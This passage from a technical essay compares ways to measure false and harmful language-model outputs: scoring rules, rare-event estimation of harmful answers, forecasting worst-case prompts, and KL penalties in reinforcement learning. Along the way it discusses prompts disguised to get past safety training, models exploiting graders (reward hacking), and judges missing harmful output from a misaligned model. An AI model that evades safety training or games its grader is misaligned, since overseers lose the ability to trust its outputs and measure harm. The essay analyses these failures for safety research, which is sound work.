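| 0.60 | 0.673 | 0.240 | 0.480 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.984 | 0.330 | 0.420 | 0.325 |
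| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.392 | 0.402 | 0.056 |

Exaggerating confidence raises the log loss and the Brier score, but it lowers the linear penalty and the entropy. Log loss and entropy are equal in the first row because entropy is the expected log loss of a model whose probabilities are correct. Entropy is therefore a good substitute for log loss only while the model is calibrated. At a reported confidence of 0.99, the expected log loss is 1.175 nats higher than in the first row, which is the KL divergence between the correct and reported probabilities.

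Proper scores reward knowledge as well as honesty. With honest reports, the expected Brier score (lower is better) is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and 0.0099 when p is 0.99. But if only stated confidence is scored, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% confidence. Training with such a rule therefore also needs a reward for correct answers.

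The simpler Brier score needs only a mark of right or wrong for the answer the model gave, while log loss over answers requires the correct answer and a way to recognise its different wordings. Log loss is also more sensitive to marking mistakes. If a marker wrongly rejects a correct answer that had a probability of 0.999, the log loss is 6.9 nats, while the simpler Brier score can't exceed 1.

### A penalty for wrong answers

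Many tests record only whether an answer is right, wrong or missing, without asking for a probability. Kalai and colleagues propose a marking scheme for such tests that still rewards honesty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

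p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9. (For t = 0.75 the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model with a 0.6 chance of being right about Canberra should answer at t = 0.5, where answering gains 0.2 points on average, and should say "I don't know" at t = 0.9, where answering loses 3 points on average.

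Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question because a model can't otherwise determine how cautious to be. One model could then do well at every threshold by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds that threshold. They call this behavioural calibration, although the sentence defining it has the inequality backwards.

The scheme uses less information than a proper scoring rule. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points whether the model's confidence was 0.91 or 0.999, whereas the log loss would be 2.4 nats at 0.91 and 6.9 at 0.999. But the scheme works on existing tests and doesn't need access to the model's probabilities. A model that is certain of a learned falsehood will still answer, but it loses 9 points each time, whereas an entropy penalty would be close to zero.

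### Comparing entropy with the evidence

Some methods avoid the need for an answer key by comparing the answer with a document. Singha (2025), in *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance*, proposes one called ECLIPSE, for questions that come with a passage of evidence. It combines semantic entropy with a measure of how far the evidence supports the answer:

lift = log P(answer | question, evidence) − log P(answer | question)

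Suppose a passage naming Canberra as Australia's capital raises the probability of "Canberra" from 0.6 to 0.95 and lowers that of "Sydney" from 0.3 to 0.02. The lift is 0.46 for Canberra and −2.71 for Sydney. Unlike semantic entropy, the lift differs between two answers to the same question. It also changes if the evidence changes, which partly answers the objection about the model's own probabilities. But if the passage wrongly named Sydney, a model that followed it would give Sydney the positive lift. ECLIPSE measures agreement with a source, so someone still has to check the source.

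Singha tested this on 100 financial questions, each with a correct answer and a deliberately altered one, for example with a changed number or a swapped name. With probabilities from GPT-3.5-turbo, a classifier that combined entropy, lift and related features had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.50 for entropy alone. The classifier needed labelled examples to learn how to weight the features.

The comparison with entropy is probably unfair. Singha defines semantic entropy so that it depends only on the question and the evidence, so the correct and altered answers to a question should have the same value. The test's design would then produce an AUROC of 0.50. The "92%" in the paper's full title has the same weakness, because it comes from comparing hallucination rates of 3.3% and 43.3% among the 30% of answers that each method rated safest, or about 2 and 26 false answers out of 60. Singha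 also acknowledges that one feature penalises contradictions with the evidence, and some of the false answers were made by introducing such contradictions.

The paper also proposes a cost that training could minimise, though Singha did not use it for training:

cost = α(H − H₀)² + λ × (estimated probability of hallucination)

Here H is the semantic entropy, H₀ is the level that suits the evidence, and α and λ weight the two parts. The first part penalises a model for being too certain or too uncertain. But the estimated probability of hallucination always falls as entropy falls, so the second part rewards confidence even when the evidence is weak. Singha proves that the cost has a single minimum as a function of H if α is large enough. However, training changes the model's parameters, and a model could reach the preferred entropy while giving most of its probability to a false answer.

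## Candidate costs for harmful outputs

Models make many of their mistakes on questions where their answers vary, so uncertainty is a reasonable starting point for measuring falsehood, but it has no such connection with harm. Suppose a model asked how to make a nerve agent gives accurate instructions with probability 0.99 and refuses otherwise. The entropy over those two meanings is 0.056 nats, and it would be the same if the model refused 99% of the time. If the same model answers ten requests for a poem about autumn with ten different poems, the semantic entropy is 2.30 nats. Training that lowered entropy would leave the model still giving the instructions and would make its poems more alike.

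### The probability of a harmful output

A more direct measure is the probability that a prompt leads to a harmful output. A judge, usually another language model, marks each output s as harmful, h(s) = 1, or not, h(s) = 0. The risk of a prompt x is the total probability of the harmful outputs:

p(x) = Σ P(s | x) h(s)

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a prompt produces a harmful output the prompt's elicitation probability. Its negative logarithm is the surprisal of harm, which makes very small risks easier to compare.

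| Probability of a harmful output | Surprisal of harm (nats) | Entropy of harmful or not (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 999 in 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 |

The entropy is the same for a model that almost never causes harm and one that almost always does. The surprisal ranks the rows correctly, but a higher surprisal is better, so the cost to minimise is log p.

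Equal increases in surprisal can prevent very different numbers of harmful outputs. Cutting the probability p of a harmful output from one in a thousand to one in a million adds 6.9 nats of surprisal, and so does cutting it from one in a million to one in a billion. Over a million answers, the first cut prevents 999 harmful outputs on average, and the second prevents about one.

Like semantic entropy, p has the same value for every answer to a given prompt. The judge's mark applies to a single output, but it doesn't come from the model's probabilities.

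### Why counting harmful answers is not enough

Drawing many outputs and counting the harmful ones gives a direct estimate of p, but a small p requires a very large sample. If p is one in a million, a million samples contain one harmful output on average, and there is a 37% chance that they contain none. Finding none would show only that p is below about three in a million, with 95% confidence. Estimating p to within about 10% would take roughly 100 million samples. At the same p, a service that answered a billion such prompts a day would still produce about 1,000 harmful outputs in that time.

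Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a small sample can miss. They asked five open models 313 harmful questions without disguising them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each question once, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per question, at least one was harmful for 74% of the questions. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached only 64%, so single answers did not show this difference between the models.

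Importance sampling needs far fewer samples. It draws outputs from an altered copy of the model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights each output to correct for the alteration:

p(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ [P(s | x) / Q(s | x)] × h(s)

Here Q is the copy's distribution and k is the number of samples. Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 0.0001 and the copy gives it with probability 0.5. Five hundred samples from the original would probably not include it. Five hundred from the copy would include it about 250 times, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the average over the 500 samples would be about 0.0001. The copy must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can, or the estimate will miss part of the risk.

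Angell and colleagues report that this method matched estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Their comparison can't show how accurate the method is for the rarest outputs, because they excluded questions for which 10,000 plain samples contained no harmful answer. If the probability of a harmful answer is 0.0001, that many samples contain only one on average. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the team tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

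A risk estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each question 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. In one case, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015, lowering the surprisal from 26.0 to 6.5 nats. A cost based on a single wording would therefore be easy to reduce without making the model much safer.

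Other methods do not need an altered copy of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling towards partial answers that look most likely to turn harmful. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use techniques from statistical physics that edit whole answers step by step. They tested these on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, and looked for text that was unusually hard to read rather than harmful.

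### Extrapolating from a model's activations

Importance sampling works only if it finds some harmful cases. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares it with a method that doesn't need to find any. The task is to estimate how often a random prompt leads to one particular token when the model always outputs its most likely token.

The researchers used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. To find the true probabilities of output tokens, they ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model. They then chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs.

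The importance sampling methods made prompts that favour the target token more common and corrected for the change. The main alternative, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), uses activations, the internal numbers that a model computes on the way to its output:

1. Run the model on random prompts and record the activations just before the logits.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across prompts.
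3. Combine every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion artificial ones.
4. Count the share of these combinations that would produce the target token.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because searching for examples can't work in some cases. For instance, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result. The probability of any particular code would still be easy to estimate, because all the codes are about equally likely.

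The ranking depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. They used a proper scoring rule that depends only on r, the true probability divided by the estimate:

loss = r − ln r − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.70, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.40. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Several methods often returned zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice.

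In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison on the same models without this adjustment, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, because uncorrelated parts are not necessarily independent. Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations, and splits a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, an event with probability one in a million can be split into six steps that each have probability 0.1, given the one before.

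When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates more heavily, QLD did better because its estimates were too high. The best estimator therefore depends on how much worse it is to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm. These results are all for single tokens in tiny models, while a harmful answer from a current model may be thousands of tokens long.

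### Forecasting the worst prompt

Developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts, but users may send it billions. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest ones in a much larger set. They found that the surprisal of harm for the worst prompt in n tends to fall as a power of n. For example, it might halve each time the number of prompts grows tenfold:

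| Number of prompts | Surprisal of harm for the worst prompt (nats) | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.02 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 0.14 |

A developer who had tested only 1,000 prompts could measure the first two rows and forecast the others. To make such forecasts, Jones and colleagues fit a line relating log n to the logarithm of the surprisal for the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

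They tested this method on prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler statistical model. The error was within one order of magnitude for 72% of forecasts. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average, so a typical forecast was fairly good but some were very poor. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error.

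Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because computing it takes only one run of the model. That probability leaves out answers that give the same information in other words, just as the probability of an exact string leaves out other wordings of a true answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts of whether the worst prompt's risk would exceed one half were right 75% of the time.

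A harmful answer can be likely across many prompts even when the worst prompt carries little risk. If each of 500,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. The forecasts assume that the prompts in use resemble those in the test, but people trying to misuse a model will change their prompts when the old ones fail.

### Training a model to lower the estimate

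Wu and Hilton suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of an unwanted output. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding prompts that cause the output and training the model on them, which developers already do and call adversarial training. Extrapolation from activations could in principle reduce the risk even when nobody can find a prompt that causes the output.

Wu and Hilton did not try this training, and it could easily go wrong. QLD assumes two parts of the activations are independent. A model could lower the estimate by changing how those parts depend on each other, without changing how often it produces the output. A model trained against a judge could also learn to write harmful answers that the judge misses, or to refuse every request. A penalty for moving too far from a reference model might limit these changes, but it wouldn't measure harm.

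*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead aims to train AI agents so that a few tasks are enough to forecast their worst case. This would make testing more reliable, but an agent that fails predictably may still do a lot of damage.

### How much a reader learns

Another approach is to measure how an answer changes the reader's beliefs. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security, measures how much an observer learns about a secret, such as a password, from what a program reveals. A traditional measure is the fall in the observer's entropy. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith argued that this could be misleading and proposed using the change in the observer's chance of guessing the secret in one try.

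A fall in entropy is a poor measure of dangerous knowledge because a reader can become certain of something false. Suppose a reader thinks four methods of making a weapon are equally likely to work. An answer that raises the probability of one method to 0.97 and lowers the others to 0.01 reduces the reader's entropy from 1.39 to 0.17 nats, whether or not that method works. To measure useful knowledge, one has to look at the reader's belief in the truth:

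gain = log(belief in the truth after) − log(belief in the truth before)

One candidate cost is the amount by which an output lowers a reader's surprisal at the truth. This is ln 9, or 2.20 nats, for a reader whose belief in the right method rises from 0.1 to 0.9. It is the same for a reader whose belief rises from 0.001 to 0.009, who is still almost certain to choose the wrong method. Multiplying by the final belief separates the two cases, giving 0.9 × 2.20 = 1.98 for the first reader and 0.009 × 2.20 = 0.02 for the second. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose this weighted measure for dangerous knowledge and prove that defences which limit it also make a model less useful.

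The gain depends on the reader as well as the answer. An expert whose belief rises from 0.95 to 0.99 gains only 0.04 nats from an answer that might teach a beginner a great deal. Computing the gain also requires knowing the dangerous truth and estimating what the reader believed before and after, so it fails the requirement that the cost be computable without knowing the truth.

### Why the same measure fails for false answers

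The measure gives the wrong result for false medical advice. Suppose a patient starts with a belief of 0.6 in the right treatment:

| Answer | Belief in the truth | Gain (nats) | Weighted gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate weapon instructions | 0.1 to 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| False weapon instructions | 0.1 to 0.02 | −1.61 | −0.03 |
| Accurate medical advice | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| False medical advice | 0.6 to 0.1 | −1.79 | −0.18 |

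Used as a cost, the gain would penalise the accurate medical advice and reward the false advice that might kill the patient. Reversing its sign would fix the medical cases but reward accurate weapon instructions. Applying the gain only to a list of dangerous facts would mean that both pieces of medical advice score zero if they reveal nothing on the list, so the false advice would count as harmless.

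The weighted version can also give a more persuasive falsehood a smaller loss, because it multiplies the gain by the final belief. If false advice lowers the patient's belief in the right treatment from 0.6 to 0.22, the weighted gain is −0.22. If more convincing advice lowers it from 0.6 to 0.001, the weighted gain is only −0.006.

The cost could be the gain for dangerous topics and its negative for all others, but someone would have to decide which truths are dangerous, because the probabilities don't determine that. Some answers also belong in both groups. The same fact about a drug may help a doctor choose a safe dose and help someone else poison a relative.

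### Severity has to come from outside

None of these probabilities indicates how bad an outcome would be. An insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent could each have a probability of one in a million, and so the same surprisal of 13.8 nats. To compare them, someone has to assign each a severity:

expected harm = Σ (probability of each kind of harm) × (its severity)

If an insult has severity 1 and occurs once in 1,000 answers, its expected harm is 0.001 per answer. If the recipe has severity 10 million and occurs once in a million answers, its expected harm is 10 per answer. With a severity of 100, the recipe's expected harm would be only 0.0001, less than the insult's, and the model's distribution can't be used to determine which severity is right.

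In Angell and colleagues' tests on harmful questions, an answer's severity affects the estimated probability of harmful output only through the judge's score. The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and an answer counts as harmful if it scores at least 0.75. An answer that scores 0.75 therefore adds as much to the estimate as one that scores 1. A different threshold would give a different probability for the same model.

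The same team also used their method to estimate how often two models hallucinated, with a different judge that scored answers for hallucination. The sampling and weighting steps work for any property that a judge can score, so the same method can estimate both falsehood and harm, but each needs its own definition and judge. Judges make mistakes, and Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful outputs that a judge doesn't detect.

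### Uncertainty scores on malicious prompts

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) nevertheless try to detect misuse from uncertainty. They average the surprisals of the first ten tokens of an answer, giving more weight to tokens whose removal would change the meaning. They call this score entropy, but it is a weighted surprisal. For example, if the three tokens of "It's Canberra." had surprisals of 0.693, 0.511 and 0.105 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score would be 0.49.

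The researchers gave each model 50 harmless prompts, 50 openly malicious ones and 50 malicious ones disguised to get past safety training, for example by mixing in unrelated words. The table shows average scores for four of the eight models, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters of scores.

| Model | Harmless | Openly malicious | Disguised | Openly malicious prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
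| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 62% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 94% |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 86% |

For Llama 3, the openly malicious prompts scored slightly lower than the harmless ones, as expected, since the model refused them all in predictable words. DeepSeek's results are more informative because it apparently answered 94% of the openly malicious prompts, yet their average score was only 0.04 above that of harmless prompts. The score rose much more when the researchers disguised the requests, although this made them no more malicious. This suggests that the score depends more on how unfamiliar the input is than on how harmful it is. Rubenbauer and colleagues describe the method as a way of detecting inputs unlike those in the training data.

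Vicuna doesn't fit either explanation well. It answered 96% of the disguised prompts, but their average score was lower than that of the harmless ones. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to weak safety training, since they expect uncertainty to rise when a model gives an answer that its training discouraged. But DeepSeek's score rose sharply, even though its safety training seems to have been equally weak.

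A better test would include harmless prompts disguised in the same way, which none of the three groups contained. If a question about exercise with unrelated words mixed in also scored 0.44 on Llama 3, the score would be measuring the disguise. The labels are also rough, because the researchers counted a prompt as answered if the first ten tokens of the response contained no phrase from a list of refusals. They acknowledge that this check works poorly for Mistral and Vicuna. It also doesn't show that the rest of the answer was harmful.

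The score could still be useful as an alarm for some models. On Llama 3, it flagged every successful disguised prompt, and 72% of its alarms were correct. But disguised prompts made up a third of that test, and the researchers set the threshold so that a quarter of harmless prompts would exceed it. If one prompt in 1,000 were a disguised attack and the rest were harmless, only about 0.4% of the alarms would be correct.

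Using the score as a training cost would be harder to justify, because a model could lower it by answering disguised requests more predictably. That would make the alarm less sensitive without making the answers safer. For refusals, low uncertainty may even be desirable. *The Invariant Energetic Cost of Constraint Persistence* (Abreu Filho, 2026) proposes, without experiments, that a robust refusal combines extra computation with low entropy.

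## Distance from a reference model

Developers already use an entropy-like penalty in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training. A grader scores the model's answers, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Graders make mistakes, and a model trained hard against one can start to produce strange text that happens to score well. To limit this, developers often subtract from the score a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model, usually the version from before reinforcement learning.

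### The objective and its solution

For a prompt x, training tries to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the trained model's distribution over answers, π_ref is the reference model's, and β is the price of each nat of divergence. If r(s) is the reward for answer s, the best possible distribution is

π*(s | x) = π_ref(s | x) × exp(r(s)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, take the reference's probabilities, multiply each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, and rescale. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(s) − β log[π(s)/π_ref(s)] must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(s) gives the formula.

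Suppose the reference model answers Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the grader gives 1 point for Canberra and 0 for the others, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies Canberra's probability by e² = 7.39, then rescales the three probabilities to 0.92, 0.06 and 0.02. This distribution is 0.26 nats from the reference, so the objective is 0.92 − 0.5 × 0.26 = 0.79. Always answering "Canberra" would score the full point but would be 0.51 nats from the reference, so the objective would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.51 = 0.74.

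*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows that maximising this objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from π to π*. In this view, the reference model serves as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

### A falsehood the reference already tells costs nothing

A trained model that copies the reference has a KL divergence of zero, whatever the reference outputs. The cost for a single answer, log[π(s)/π_ref(s)], is also zero for every answer, true or false, at the start of training, when the model is still identical to the reference.

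The penalty can even preserve a false answer. Suppose the reference model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Sydney" with probability 0.99 and "Canberra" with probability 0.01. A model that keeps these probabilities incurs no penalty, while one that reverses them diverges from the reference by 4.5 nats. If β is 0.5 and the grader gives 1 point for "Canberra" and none for "Sydney", the optimal model still answers "Sydney" 93% of the time.

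The formula also doesn't correct errors that the grader misses. It multiplies the probabilities of all answers with the same reward by the same factor, so a wrong answer that the grader accepts stays as likely relative to the right one as it was in the reference model. In practice, this ratio can change because training takes many small steps on weights that all prompts share, often with little or no KL penalty.

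Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) measured this in *Wrong the Same Way* with a tiny model that learned 64 single-digit multiplications. The grader accepted the right answer to each problem and one wrong one. Before reinforcement learning, an average of 13% of accepted answers were wrong, and the formula predicts that this share stays fixed. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem. When the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64, the share averaged 16%, but the runs varied widely and the median was below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, it rose by 60 percentage points on average.

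Li and colleagues attribute this to the shared weights. When the grader accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others, and when the grader rejects it, it becomes less likely. Training can therefore remove inherited errors or amplify them, depending on which of the model's errors the grader mistakenly accepts.

### How much harm a KL limit allows

A KL limit is more useful against harm, provided that the reference rarely causes any. Suppose the reference gives the harmful answers to a prompt a total probability of q, and the trained model gives them p. Then

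KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

The right-hand side is the divergence computed only from whether each answer is harmful. The full divergence also includes the differences within the harmful and harmless groups, and these can't be negative.

If q is one in a million and p is one half, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 13.12 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 6.2 nats. A model that stays within 6 nats of the reference therefore can't give harmful answers to this prompt half the time. The bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because a model can reach it exactly by multiplying the probabilities of all harmful answers by one factor and those of all harmless answers by another. The formula for the optimum does this if the grader mistakenly rewards harmful answers.

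A divergence of 6.2 nats is small for a long answer. Tang and Munos (2025) note in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* that the divergence of a whole sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token therefore adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens. The table shows what the bound permits at that rate when q is one in a million.

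| Length of answer | Total divergence | Highest possible probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 0.1 nats | 1.2% |
| 50 tokens | 1 nat | 9.5% |
| 500 tokens | 10 nats | 76% |
| 700 tokens | 14 nats | 100% |

At 700 tokens, there is no longer any guarantee. Chung and colleagues measured an average answer length of 7,035 tokens for Qwen 3 32B on problem solving. At that length, the divergence would have to stay below 0.0009 nats per token to keep the total under 6.2.

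A low average can also hide a large departure in one place. The choice between refusing and complying may depend on the first token, and a model could diverge from the reference by the full 6.2 nats there and match it afterwards, which averages 0.012 nats per token over 500 tokens. The objective also averages over prompts, so if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a divergence of 6.2 nats on it adds only 0.006 nats to the overall average.

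The guarantee also depends on q, the reference's own probability of harm. Developers have to estimate q separately, and it can change with the wording of the prompt. If Phi-4 were the reference, the rewording that raised Angell and colleagues' estimate would reduce the distance needed to reach a harm probability of one half from 12.3 nats to 2.6.

Research on copyright has produced stricter limits. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" one trained without the protected work. It bounds the model's probability of producing any kind of output by a multiple of the safe model's probability. With ordinary KL divergence, this bound requires the log ratio of the two models' probabilities to stay close to its average on nearly every answer. That condition fails badly in the one-in-a-million example, where the log ratio is 13.1 for the harmful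 answers and −0.7 for the harmless ones.

*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) uses the maximum KL divergence, the largest log ratio of any answer rather than the average. With a limit of 6.2 nats, no answer could become more than about 500 times as likely as under the reference model, and the probability of harm could rise only to about one in 2,000. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) keeps the ordinary KL divergence but limits it over the whole text, which at least stops the permitted total from growing with length.

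### Estimating the divergence from samples

Nobody can compute the divergence exactly, because a model can write far too many different answers. Developers estimate it from samples instead. For an answer or token s drawn from the trained model, let w = π_ref(s)/π(s). The three common estimators are

- K1 = −log w, the log ratio
- K2 = ½ (log w)², half its square
- K3 = w − 1 − log w, the ratio minus one minus its log

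Suppose the trained model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B a probability of 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The true divergence is 0.368 nats, and its gradient with respect to the logit of A is 0.198.

| Estimator | If the sample is A | If the sample is B | Average value | Average gradient in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 |
| K2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | 0.198 |
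| K3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0.400 |

K1 and K3 are unbiased as values, meaning they are right on average, but K2 is biased. K3 is never negative and varies much less than K1 between samples when the two distributions are close. K3 is a reasonable choice for monitoring a model during training.

A change in the weights alters both the number computed for each answer and how often the model gives that answer. If a developer puts the estimate in the loss and uses automatic differentiation, the gradient includes only the first effect. Tang and Munos worked out the result for each estimator. K1 has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise and doesn't hold the model near the reference. K2 gives the correct gradient even though its value is wrong. K3 gives the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), which has the two distributions swapped. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results.

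Swapping the distributions changes what the model learns. In the Australian example with β = 0.5, training with K3 in the loss would push the probability of Canberra toward 0.85 instead of 0.92.

A developer can also subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat it as a fixed number. The reinforcement learning algorithm then accounts for how often the model gives each answer, and K1 produces the correct gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the options by training Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems:

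| Estimator | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| K1 | Correct gradient, stable training | Zero gradient on average, often unstable |
| K3 | Wrong gradient, partial or complete collapse | Wrong gradient, stable training |

GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, made K3 in the loss popular. It was stable, but K1 in the reward gave better models. In relative terms, Qwen's scores with K1 were about 6% higher on maths and 19% higher on science questions outside its training, and Llama's were 16% and 4% higher. Shah and colleagues didn't test K2, but *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) did, on models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. Training stayed smooth with K2 in the loss, but with K1 the estimated divergence fell sharply below zero and training became unstable.

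Even with the right estimator, a loss that treats each token separately gives at best part of the gradient for the whole answer, because early tokens affect which tokens come later. Large training runs also often use answers from a slightly older version of the model, which biases all of these gradients. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) finds that this bias generally affects K2 less than K1 or K3, and proposes a hybrid with K3's value and K2's gradient.

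Two developers who use the same β may therefore be limiting different quantities. The bound on harm holds only for the trained model's actual divergence, so a developer who relies on the bound should measure that divergence after training.

### Graders that make extreme errors

Even a correctly computed penalty may not stop a model from exploiting the grader. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as an answer's true value plus an error. They prove that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential.

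For example, suppose the reference model writes an answer with a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A trained model raises this probability to 10/t and otherwise behaves like the reference. These rare answers then contribute at least 10 to the trained model's average reward, whatever the value of t.

| Threshold t | Trained model's probability of exceeding it | KL if the reference's probability is 1/t³ | KL if it is e⁻ᵗ |
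|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the model can get the same average reward for almost no divergence by going after rarer and more extreme errors. With the exponential tail, the price stays at about 10 nats. If the high rewards are all errors, the first model is no more useful than the reference, an outcome that Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.)

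The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and divergence. But they also prove that if error and true value are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty increases true value without limit.

Their tests suggest that real graders are light-tailed. Rewards from two open reward models looked roughly normal in most samples, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for text that one of the models would score too highly. A language model that gave the best example they found as 1% of its answers would be 13.35 nats from the reference model, and its average reward would rise by only 0.026. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse errors elsewhere.

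The independence assumption is less well supported. In 2023 Gao and colleagues found that as a model moves away from the reference, true quality rises and then falls, even though the grader's score keeps improving. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features which earn undeserved reward also make answers worse. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that explicit KL penalties increased the grader's reward at the same divergence, but not the true reward. According to *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such penalties limit the total gain in reward, whether the model earned it or hacked it.

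The simplest remedy for heavy tails is to bound the reward. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, its average can't exceed the reference model's average by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.1 when the KL divergence is 0.02 nats. Many graders that only mark answers right or wrong are already bounded. But a bound can introduce errors when the real stakes are extreme. For example, if a share-trading agent gets the same reward for every loss past some limit, it has no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one once both are past that limit.

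Another remedy is to change the divergence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose Rényi divergence, which gives more weight to answers whose probability has risen a lot:

D_α(P ‖ Q) = log Σ P(i) [P(i)/Q(i)]^(α−1) / (α − 1)

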